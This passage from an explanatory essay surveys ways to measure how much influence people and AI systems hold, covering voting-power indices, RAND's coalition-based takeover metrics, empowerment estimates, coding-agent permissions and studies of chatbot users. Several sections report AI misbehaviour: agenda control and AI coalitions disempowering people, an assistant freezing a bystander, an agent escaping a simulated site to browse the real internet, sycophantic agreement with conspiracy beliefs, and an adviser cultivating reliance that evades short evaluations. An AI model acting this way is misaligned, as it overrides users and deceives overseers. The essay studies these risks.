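Influence, unlike a prize, has no fixed total, so a group's share can rise while each member's influence falls. Suppose the committee raises its quota from four votes to seven, so that every motion needs unanimous support. All five members now have equal power, so the people's share rises from 36% to 80%. But each person is now pivotal only when everyone else votes yes, so their chance of being pivotal falls from 1/8 to 1/16. The people's larger share therefore doesn't mean that the AI system's influence was transferred to them.

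Empowerment has no fixed total either. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv placed two agents in a grid world and found that the agents' empowerment varied with how much they interacted and how much information they shared.

Even when two agents don't interfere with each other, there is more than one way to calculate each agent's share of influence. Suppose a person can choose between 4 outcomes and an AI system between 16, and a new technology raises these numbers to 8 and 1,024. In bits, the person goes from 2 to 3 and the AI system from 4 to 10, so the person's share falls from 33% to 23%. If we add the numbers of outcomes instead of the bits, the person's share falls from 20% to 0.8%. Adding bits is better justified, because the bits of independent agents add up to the bits they have together. But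 in both calculations, the person's share falls even though their options have doubled.

### Counting coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organization RAND, track who can make decisions together instead of calculating one percentage. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else does. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Their three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the mix of humans and AI systems in them.

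Five of the 16 coalitions that can pass a motion on the committee are minimal, meaning that each needs all its members to pass it. Four of these consist of the AI system and one person, and the fifth consists of all four people. This list is more informative than the AI system's share of 64%, because it shows that the four people can pass a motion without the AI system, which always needs at least one of them.

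Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people could lose collective control. The first is *disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose one of the four people loses their vote and the quota stays at four. All four together could pass a motion without the AI system, but the remaining three cannot. Yet the chance of being pivotal is still 0.875 for the AI system and 0.125 for each remaining person, so a monitor who tracked only these chances would miss the change.

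The second route is *AI enfranchisement*, in which AI systems become members of the groups that make decisions. If a second AI system joins the original committee with one vote, the two AI systems can pass a motion without any human support.

In the third, *agenda control*, AI systems shape which alternatives reach people. Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people may not know about the options an AI system has excluded. People could then cast every vote in the final decision, and a list of the coalitions that can win it would show no loss of human control.

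An agenda setter without a vote can have a great deal of power. Suppose three voters have £30 each, the agenda setter has £10, and any two voters can approve a new division of the £100. If the voters look only one step ahead, the setter can take almost everything in three proposals:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £30 | £30 | £30 | £10 | |
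| First proposal | £0 | £31 | £31 | £38 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| Second proposal | £1 | £0 | £32 | £67 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | £2 | £1 | £0 | £97 | Voters 1 and 2 |

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that an agenda setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point, even when voters foresee its later proposals and could refuse the first one. The result requires that the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the earlier votes, and that preferences meet a condition that holds for problems such as dividing money. The model also assumes that everyone's preferences are known, but real agenda setters can only estimate them.

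Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and suggest monitoring how close a society is to it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from it. The AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI systems from so many institutions would be costly.

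These reasons apply only if the coalition consists of AI systems, which the formal description does not require. A single minimal coalition could also be a human dictator, the five members of the committee if every motion needs unanimity, or the person and AI system who set the lamp's two switches at once. The number of minimal coalitions can also move further from one when AI systems become able to act without people, as it does when adding the second AI system to the committee raises the number from five to ten.

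The mix of members therefore matters more than the number of coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military decisions. Every decisive coalition on the original committee includes at least one person, but this is weak protection if the AI system needs to persuade only one of four people and can choose which one.

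### Adding up people's power

Heitzig and Potham also avoid dividing a total between humans and AI. They combine the power of individual people into one number that an AI system could try to increase. If I_*h* is the individual power of person *h*, measured in bits by how many possible goals the person could attain, then aggregate human power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_*h*),

where the sum runs over all people and ξ is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters.

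The sum measures disempowerment, so a larger sum means a lower P. Someone with no power (0 bits) adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2^ξ, and an extremely powerful person adds almost nothing. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, including that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P.

The formula gives strong protection to a person's last bit of choice. Suppose *k* + 1 people each have 1 bit, so that their disempowerment adds up to (*k* + 1)/2^ξ. If one of them falls to zero, that person alone adds 1, and the sum exceeds 1 however powerful the others become. So if

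*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1,

no gain to the other *k* people can make up for the loss. When ξ is 2, one person's last bit outweighs any gains to three others, and when ξ is 10, it outweighs any gains to 1,023. A value of 33 would protect it against gains to everyone else alive. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they think that the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

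The choice of ξ can change which policy is best for people. Suppose the four people on the committee vote by coin toss and the AI system follows one of three policies. With an exponent of 1 and no discount in the measure of individual power, the results are:

| AI system's policy | People's individual power | P if ξ = 1 | P if ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.17 bits each | −1.83 | −1.66 |
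| Copy one person | 1 bit for that person, 0 for the others | −1.81 | −1.70 |
| Follow the people's majority, and toss a coin if they tie | 0.46 bits each | −1.54 | −1.08 |

If ξ is 1, copying one person is slightly better than tossing a coin, although it leaves the other three people with no influence. If ξ is 2, copying one person is worse than tossing a coin. Following the majority is the best of the three policies in both cases.

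Heitzig and Potham suggest that P could help people reason about the balance of power between humanity and AI, but P can't serve as humanity's share in a percentage split. Every additional person lowers P, because everyone adds something to the sum. For example, if *n* people have the same individual power I, then P is ξI − log₂ *n*, which falls as *n* grows. That is reasonable for a measure of disempowerment, but it makes comparisons with a single AI system's power hard to interpret.

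The aggregate also leaves out what people can do as a group. The four people on the committee can pass any motion together, but P depends only on what each can do individually. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead measure the power of every group to attain collective goals. This would include the influence people have together, but it would require deciding what those goals are and how to combine the scores of overlapping groups.

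An AI system that increases P may increase its own power even more. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a system that does research and shares its findings, some of which only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if people also gained power. Someone concerned about humanity's relative position would also want to measure the AI system's power.

### Helping one person at another's expense

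Total human influence can rise even as particular people lose influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI assistant that helps one person reduces the influence of a bystander. They used five-by-five grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they succeeded.

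The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. They trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random, and counted a decrease as disempowerment. The percentages of layouts in which this happened were:

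| What the assistant could do | Assistant increased user's empowerment | Assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants but a large one for the two stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

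The bystander also lost influence in less obvious ways. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that blocked the way because moving it would not have helped the user.

The trapped bystander case shows how much the results depend on the baseline. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes move the box by accident, so one that leaves it alone counts as disempowering the bystander. Compared with having no assistant, leaving the box alone would not reduce the bystander's empowerment. Several of the percentages are also close to half, roughly what one would expect if training were equally likely to raise or lower the bystander's empowerment. The 96% result is much stronger evidence of systematic harm.

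Another limitation is how the researchers estimated empowerment. They measured how much a person's next move revealed about that person's position three steps later, assuming that everyone, including the assistant, would move at random. This detects boxes that are already in the way, but it can miss an assistant that is about to block the bystander's next move.

Yang and colleagues also tried training an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 more layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also caused the user to reach fewer goals. The sum weighted both people equally, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no objectively correct way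 to choose the weights.

A single figure for "humans" would hide conflicts between a user and a bystander. If an assistant gives the user 2 bits of power and takes 1 bit from the bystander, the human total rises by 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's formula may count the same change as a loss, depending on how much power each person started with and on the value of the formula's parameter ξ.

### What a percentage would need

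A statement about the human share of influence could be meaningful if people first agreed on which agents to count, which of them act as one, what order they move in, and what each can see before moving. For example, if the committee's five members are separate agents who vote at the same time, the people have 36% of the normalized Banzhaf power. Readers can check that figure, and those who think the people would act together can explain why they prefer 100%.

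This agreement would be much harder to reach for a whole society. Whether a thousand copies of a model are one agent depends on whether they would act together when it mattered, and the same is true of a thousand voters. A company whose staff and AI systems make decisions jointly doesn't clearly belong on either side, and assigning it to the side that formally signs the decisions would ignore who prepared them.

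The exact percentage matters less if the aim is to detect change. Researchers could keep the same agents, groupings and order of moves each year and track the percentage over time. They would still need to report amounts as well as shares, because a change like the committee's switch to unanimity would otherwise look like a gain for people. They would also need to revise the groupings if people or AI systems began to act together, since that alone can raise the human share of the committee's power from 36% to 100%.

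## Whether influence can be measured outside toy models

Anyone can check the committee's percentages, because the voting rule fixes the result for every pattern of votes, but a company or a government has no complete rule linking people's choices to results. Most of the measures depend on what would happen if agents made choices they have never made, which a record of past events alone can't show.

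| Measure | What one has to know |
|---|---|
| Power indices | The voting rule, and how members' votes move together |
| Average causal effect, information flow | What happens after interventions, from experiments or a causal model |
| Degree of responsibility | Every equation in a causal model, and what actually happened |
| Empowerment | The probability of each result for every sequence of actions |
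| POWER | The same probabilities, and a distribution over rewards |
| Individual power | A list of goals, how a person would pursue each one, and how others would act |
| Guaranteed value | Everything other agents could do, including things they never would |

### What the measures cost to compute

Calculating a voter's influence can take too long even when all the necessary information is available. The number of coalitions doubles with each added voter, from 1,024 with ten voters to more than a million with twenty. The number of voter orderings used in the Shapley–Shubik index grows faster, from 3.6 million to more than 2 × 10¹⁸ over the same range. If a voting rule only adds up votes, one can count how many coalitions reach each total instead of listing them all, but this shortcut doesn't work for every rule.

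Empowerment has a similar problem over longer time horizons, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with 12 actions has 144 sequences of two steps and about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of fifteen. In the block world with the lava stream, empowerment was therefore estimated from a sample of 1,000 sequences instead of all of them.

Degree of responsibility can be computationally hard to calculate. An event has a responsibility above zero exactly when it is a cause, so calculating responsibility is at least as hard as identifying causes. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) reports that identifying causes under Halpern and Pearl's original definition is NP-complete when every variable has two values, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Under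 the revised definition, even checking a proposed answer can take a long search, because the outcome must survive every subset of the proposed changes. These results concern the worst cases, and responsibility in a simple majority vote is still easy to calculate.

Drawing coalitions at random and counting how often a voter is pivotal avoids much of the computation needed for an exact measure. With 10,000 draws, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true value, however many voters there are. But if a voter is pivotal only one time in a million, the estimate will almost certainly be zero.

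In *InfluenceNet*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) trained neural networks to estimate power indices directly. They generated 200,000 artificial games for each training set and used sampling to calculate the training targets. The errors were generally small but became more noticeable when a game had a different number of agents from the training games. Methods like these save computing time, but someone still has to specify the rule that determines what each group of agents can achieve.

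### Where software sets the rules

Computer permissions are a real setting whose rules researchers can work out. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run programs for a user. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project's workspace, and found the smallest groups of participants that could produce each one under 13 configurations of three products. A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant and 1/3 if it needs two. Its overall score is the average across all 599 outcomes.

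In one configuration of OpenAI's Codex, the user has to approve certain actions. The AI assistant can produce 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval, so it scores 0.764 and the user 0.233. In the "full access" configuration, the assistant can produce all 599 outcomes alone and scores 1. Switching to full access adds only two outcomes to the total, but the assistant no longer needs the user's approval for the 279 that required it.

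In the default configuration of Google's Gemini CLI, 473 outcomes require the user's confirmation. Adding an AI reviewer lowers the user's score from 0.395 to 0.263 only because each group now has three members instead of two. The user can still block the same 473 outcomes. The scores weight every outcome equally and don't show whether users read the requests they approve.

### Empowerment from text logs

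Researchers have also begun to estimate influence without knowing the environment's rules. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used text logs of AI agents that browse websites or use software tools. They first used a pretrained language model to convert the text into numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. They then trained a network to recognize what an agent would see later, once from the current page alone and once from the page together with the agent's action. The estimate, in bits, is how much knowing the action improves the network's performance.

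Song and colleagues compared the estimates with directly calculated values in simple text games and found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. They then tested four language models on simulated websites. In three of the four test areas, models with higher estimates also performed better. In the fourth, online shopping, there was no such relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page.

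Some high scores did not reflect competence. One model scored well on a simulated discussion site partly because it left the site in 40% of its sessions and browsed the real internet. In a customer service test, smaller models outscored larger ones because they made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. Both are practical versions of the switches that serve no goal.

The method did better at identifying an important step. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could administer a shop. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, which is negative because of the approximation. A monitor could use such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something, without anyone having to list every kind of access in advance.

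This measure is not empowerment in the original sense, because it uses the agents' actual behavior instead of the pattern of actions that would maximize their influence. The agents in these tests varied their actions partly because the researchers gave them different tasks, so some of the measured influence may belong to whoever set the task. The task also shapes an agent's later actions, so an early action can predict where the agent ends up without causing it.

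### Indicators for whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence with separate indicators for the economy, culture and politics:

| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the amount AI systems spend without supervision |
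| Culture | The proportions of widely consumed content that people and AI systems create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI systems can persuade people or create ideologies |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation; the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security; how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

They also suggest watching how influence in one area turns into influence in another, for example when AI systems take part in lobbying.

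Unlike RAND's counts of decisive coalitions, most of these indicators don't require a list of who can decide what. Some can also be compared with long historical records. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would stand out. But such a fall could mean that human investors had gained at the expense of human workers, so Kulveit and colleagues want a separate figure for AI.

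A share of decisions or content is only a proxy for influence. An AI system that buys exactly the stocks its client names carries out 100% of the transactions but has almost no influence of its own, because a different instruction would have led to a different purchase. By contrast, an AI system that chooses which five job applicants a manager sees may have a great deal of influence, even if the records show that the manager made every appointment. Kulveit and colleagues include a version of this problem in their open questions, asking how to distinguish AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces their influence.

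Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, shows that the share of content agents write can be a misleading measure of their influence. In principle, AI agents wrote everything on it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The agents' software activated them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person was prompting them. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% posted regularly, 55% irregularly, and the rest fell in between. Li also examined six viral phenomena, including agents' claims to be conscious, and traced none to a clearly autonomous agent.

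After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to log their agents back in. Accounts with irregular timing made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 37% overall, which supports the idea that people were actively running those accounts. Timing is still indirect evidence, since technical faults can disrupt a schedule and an owner can tell an agent what to post without changing when it posts. The 55% is therefore a rough estimate of how many accounts people were prompting, and it does not measure people's share of the influence.

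### Distorted judgement in chats

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of individual users so far, covering 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

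A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since random ratings would fall within one level 50% to 75% of the time.

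Severe potential for distorted beliefs was more common than for the other two distortions. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Typically, Claude agreed too readily with users' existing beliefs, such as that they were victims of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

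Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

None of these figures measures influence over outcomes. By this definition, a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is empowered, even though they can change very little. Someone who lets an AI system write a public comment that misrepresents their views is disempowered in that situation, but could still have written an accurate one. A single transcript also doesn't show what happened next or what the person would have believed without the conversation.

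Users' own impressions are not a reliable substitute. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used diaries, interviews and observation to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Many felt more capable, and one credited AI with winning her more respect and higher pay at work. Fewer felt better able to deal with complex institutions, and those who felt more personal agency rarely felt they had power over how AI would affect society. Beacock and colleagues caution that feeling more capable may not lead to material gains. Because all the participants had chosen to use chatbots daily, the study also missed people who had tried them and given up.

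### Benchmarks of supportive behaviour

Another approach is to test whether AI assistants behave in ways that should help people stay in control. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on 3,000 simulated user queries covering six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

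Another language model marked each reply out of ten. For instance, a reply lost seven points if it gave the complete solution to a student who had asked only for guidance. Support was low to moderate overall and varied between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, measured by whether a model respects a user's unusual priorities.

These scores describe an assistant's replies, and the effect of those replies on users is an assumption. An experienced user might have more control with an assistant that answers immediately than with one that keeps asking questions. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency and call for randomized trials.

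A test of single replies also can't detect reliance that builds up over many exchanges. In Oberman's model of an AI adviser, the fraction *ε* of a person's behaviour that follows the advice changes after each message to

(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how strongly the message encourages reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 5% and reliance never fades, a person who starts with none will follow the advice 5% of the time after one message and 64% of the time after twenty. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser that wants approval does best by simply answering questions if sessions last fifteen rounds, but by cultivating reliance if they last sixteen. An evaluator who tested it only in fifteen-round sessions would find nothing wrong.

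### A minimum from interaction logs

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra et al.) derives a lower bound on goal revelation, the number of bits an observer learns about a person's goal from events. This is therefore also a lower bound on the person's empowerment, and one can calculate it from the logs of a system in use.

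The calculation needs only two numbers. One is *p*, the fraction of sessions in which people attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is *q*, the fraction that would succeed if one paired each session with a goal picked at random. Then

goal revelation ≥ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)].

Goal revelation measures how much the real pairs of goals and sessions differ from random pairs. Recording only whether each goal was attained discards some of that difference and adds none, so the formula gives a minimum value for goal revelation.

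Suppose users have 20 equally likely goals and each session satisfies two of them on average, whether or not the user wanted those two. A goal picked at random would then succeed 10% of the time. The success rate determines how many bits the logs certify:

| Users who attain their goal | Minimum goal revelation |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.97 bits |
| 50% | 0.74 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 0.15 bits |

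Identifying the goal with certainty would take log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. The last row is above zero because, as with the swapped buttons, reliable failure also gives information about what people wanted. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to check that *p* is higher than *q*.

The result depends on accurate labels for what each person wanted and whether they got it. If each session really satisfies four of the 20 goals on average, *q* is 20%, and an 80% success rate certifies only 1.20 bits. The calculation also misses the loss of anything that isn't on the list of goals. If people stop asking for things that the system won't do, their success rate may rise while their options shrink. The formula would then no longer strictly apply, because it assumes that all the listed goals are equally likely. Logs of one-hour sessions also can't show whether someone attained a goal that takes a year.

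The proof also assumes that people choose their goals before the session starts, regardless of what the system does. If a shopping assistant persuades customers to want what it is about to offer them, their goals and the results will match closely, even though it was the assistant that influenced the customers.

### Experiments that vary human input

Researchers can rule out this kind of reversed influence by choosing people's instructions at random and recording what happens. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, did something similar with text. They gave language models a complete text to polish, a summary, a title or only a subject. They then measured the human contribution as the fraction of the output's information that the input accounts for:

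1 − log P(output | input) / log P(output).

The measured contribution fell as the input became less detailed. When Xie and colleagues applied the measure to real conversations, it gave 93% for one editing request and 16% for one creative request.

This measures how much of the wording came from the person, which can be very different from their influence. If someone asks for a long letter accepting a job offer, the AI supplies most of the words, but the person makes the only choice that matters to the employer. An experiment on influence should therefore vary what people ask for, not just how much detail they give.

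Suppose a company uses an AI system to help choose one supplier from each of many pairs of similar suppliers. For each pair, a coin toss decides which supplier the manager asks for. If the company hires the requested supplier 80% of the time, the manager's request has an average causal effect of 60 percentage points and carries 0.28 bits of information about the result. Researchers could also randomize the AI system's recommendation independently of the manager's request. Comparing all four combinations of request and recommendation would show how much each matters and whether the effect of one depends on the other, as with the two switches of the staircase lamp.

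Researchers can't randomly assign national policies, but outages and staggered introductions of AI systems can sometimes substitute for random assignment, as the Moltbook shutdown did. Even a well-run trial measures influence only over the decisions it covers and under the conditions of the trial, so it can't show what a deferential AI system could do if it stopped deferring.

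## What happens to the measures over very long horizons

A company's choice of supplier may matter for a few years, but claims about who steers civilization concern centuries or longer. Over that time, chance and later decisions can undo most of what anyone does now.

### How influence fades

Suppose an agent sets a switch to one of two positions and then leaves it alone. At each later step, the switch has a 1% chance of flipping. This is equivalent to a 2% chance that someone resets it by tossing a coin, because half of those resets leave it where it was. The probability that no reset has happened after *n* steps is therefore 0.98ⁿ, which is also the average causal effect of the agent's choice on the switch's position. The agent's empowerment over that position is 1 − H(*p*), where *p* = (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2 is the chance that the switch is in the position the agent didn't choose.

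| Steps later | Chance the switch is where the agent put it | Average causal effect | Bits that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

If the switch locks as soon as the agent sets it, the whole bit survives at every horizon. If it locks after one step, 0.92 bits survive. Locking can also be gradual. If the chance of a flip starts at 1% and halves at every step, the surviving information levels off at 0.86 bits. Over a long enough horizon, a measure will therefore mostly reflect choices that become hard to reverse.

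An agent can also keep its influence by staying at the switch. If it can reset the switch at every step, it has 0.92 bits of influence over the position at step 100, but all of this comes from its last action. A claim about long-run influence therefore has to specify when both the actions and the outcomes occur. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of empowerment that makes this possible by leaving a gap between the last action and the first state that counts. A long gap excludes whatever an agent achieves only by staying in place.

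Influence can be important even if it fades. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Christian Tarsney compares spending $1 million on pandemic prevention with spending it on public health programmes that would add 10,000 years of healthy life. Later events, which Tarsney calls "exogenous nullifying events", can wipe out the difference made by preventing a catastrophe, much as the resets do. But if civilization keeps growing, even a small chance that the difference survives could be worth more than 10,000 healthy years. Measures of influence don't include the size of the stakes, so they can't settle such comparisons.

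### Whole trajectories and discounting

Closed-loop empowerment can cover everything that happens on the way to a distant state, not only the state itself. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* proves an upper bound on this empowerment that grows in proportion to the number of steps. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, the limit is about one bit per step, so an agent could accumulate hundreds of bits just by acting for a long time.

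This total gives very little weight to how long effects last, so an agent that makes many brief changes could score higher than one that makes a single lasting change. Directed information leaves out whatever earlier observations already revealed, so a locked switch adds 1 bit whether it stays in place for a hundred steps or a million. The unlocked switch adds 0.92 bits, but an agent that resets it at every step for 100 steps gets 92 bits, even if nothing it does lasts beyond the next reset.

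Discounted measures have the opposite problem, because they reduce the weight of the far future by assumption. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per year, outcomes more than 100 years away get 37% of the total weight and those more than 1,000 years away get 0.004%. If γ is 0.95, outcomes more than 100 years away get 0.6%.

The discount rate can also change which position has more POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that how much an action seeks POWER depends on the discount rate. Suppose one position offers an immediate choice of three permanent states, and another offers a choice of ten after 100 years without any choices. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the first position has a POWER of 0.75. The second has a POWER of 0.65 when the discount rate γ is 0.99, and 0.87 when γ is 0.999.

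If γ is exactly 1, staying put always gives an agent the most POWER, because delay doesn't reduce the value of rewards and the agent can still make every choice later. So an agent that could lock the switch but hasn't has as much potential influence as one about to lock it. This assumes that the opportunity will last, which is doubtful when other agents are competing for it.

Heitzig and Potham use two discount rates, one for goals that take longer to reach and one for the power people have at later times. They argue that their AI system would still avoid disempowering people in the far future. Its choices depend on differences between logarithmic scores, and delaying everything lowers all the scores by the same amount.

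That protection weakens when an option also has near-term effects. Suppose γ is 0.99 per step and the exponent in the measure of individual power is 1. If all of a person's goals are 100 steps away, being able to reach two of them instead of one adds one bit. If the person can also reach eight other goals immediately, the same improvement adds only 0.06 bits, and if the distant goals are 1,000 steps away instead of 100, it adds less than 0.00001 bits.

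### Chaos and the outcome partition

Over long horizons, it matters even more which futures count as different. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. A simple example is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step, with any whole part dropped, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Two starting values a billionth apart differ by about 0.5 after 29 steps.

Suppose an agent can nudge the starting value by any of 1,024 amounts, each a billionth larger than the last. Suppose also that the starting value is known exactly, nothing else disturbs the system, and every difference between outcomes counts, however small. The agent can then select any of 1,024 futures at any horizon, which gives it 10 bits of influence. By this standard, a head of state and a passer-by would have equal influence over the distant future if they had equally many ways to disturb the air.

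Now suppose the outcome is only whether the number ends up in the upper or lower half of the range. After 29 steps, an agent that knows the starting value exactly can choose either half, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If the agent knows the starting value only to within a thousandth, it can't tell which nudge leads to which half, and its empowerment is almost zero. Its nudge still makes a difference, since a slightly different one could have led to the other half. In a chaotic system, an agent can therefore be a cause of a major event without being able to choose whether it happens.

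Tiomkin and colleagues explain why chaos affects empowerment by showing that, for small actions and random noise, empowerment depends on how sensitive later states are to earlier actions. They relate this sensitivity to *Lyapunov exponents*, the rates at which nearby trajectories move apart. High sensitivity is useful to an agent balancing a pole, because a small push can produce many different results. Over longer periods, chaos amplifies unpredictable disturbances as well as the agent's push, so the agent can no longer control which result it gets.

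Counting only broad features avoids giving everyone a high score, but leaves almost everyone with a score close to zero. Suppose one person's choices can change the chance that civilization exists in 1,000 years from 50% to 50.0001%. The average causal effect is one in a million, but the person's empowerment is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits, because empowerment is roughly proportional to the square of the effect when the effect is small. Bits are therefore a particularly poor scale for comparing small influences on the far future.

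An agent's influence over a broad feature also depends on how that feature is defined. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans went extinct but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilization. Even if that didn't happen, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. If these estimates are right, someone who prevents human extinction has much less influence over whether our region contains a civilization than over whether it contains a human one.

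### Choosing features by their value and duration

One way to choose an outcome partition is to start with features of the world that matter and ask how long they last. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, divide the effect of an event on such a feature into three factors. Let *V* be the total value the feature contributes if the event happens and *T* the time for which the feature exists. If the event changes these by Δ*V* and Δ*T* compared with what would otherwise have happened, then

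- *significance* is Δ*V*/Δ*T*, the value added per unit of extra time;
- *persistence* is *T*, how long the feature lasts;
- *contingency* is Δ*T*/*T*, the fraction of that time that depends on the event.

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives Δ*V*. In their example, a feature could contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, and the event makes it exist in the first and fourth as well. Persistence is 4, contingency is 1/2 and significance is 9/2, so the event adds 9 units.

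In an alternative version, significance is the feature's average value per period once the event has happened, here 15/4. Contingency is then the fraction of the feature's total value that depends on the event, here 9/15. The product is still 9. Significance no longer depends on what would otherwise have happened, but contingency becomes harder to estimate.

In this framework, a choice adds much more value over a long period if its result is locked in. Suppose a switch produces 1 unit of value in every year that it is on, and someone turns it on at the start of a 1,000-year period. If the switch has a 1% chance of flipping each year, it will be on for an average of 524.5 years, compared with 475.5 if they had turned it off. Contingency is therefore 0.093, and the choice adds 49 units. If the switch locks immediately, contingency is 1 and the choice adds 1,000 units. Over 10,000 years, the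 choice would still add 49 units without the lock, but 10,000 with it.

Contingency excludes changes that would have happened anyway, and significance excludes lasting changes that matter little, which may include the QWERTY keyboard layout. The three factors together measure a change in value, so people who disagree about what is good will assign different scores to the same act. An agent that replaces one feature with an equally valuable one scores zero, although it may have changed the course of history. The factors can help researchers decide which outcomes to study, but researchers need a separate causal measure to determine how far an agent controls those outcomes. MacAskill and colleagues present the framework as a heuristic.

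### Why some effects might not wash out

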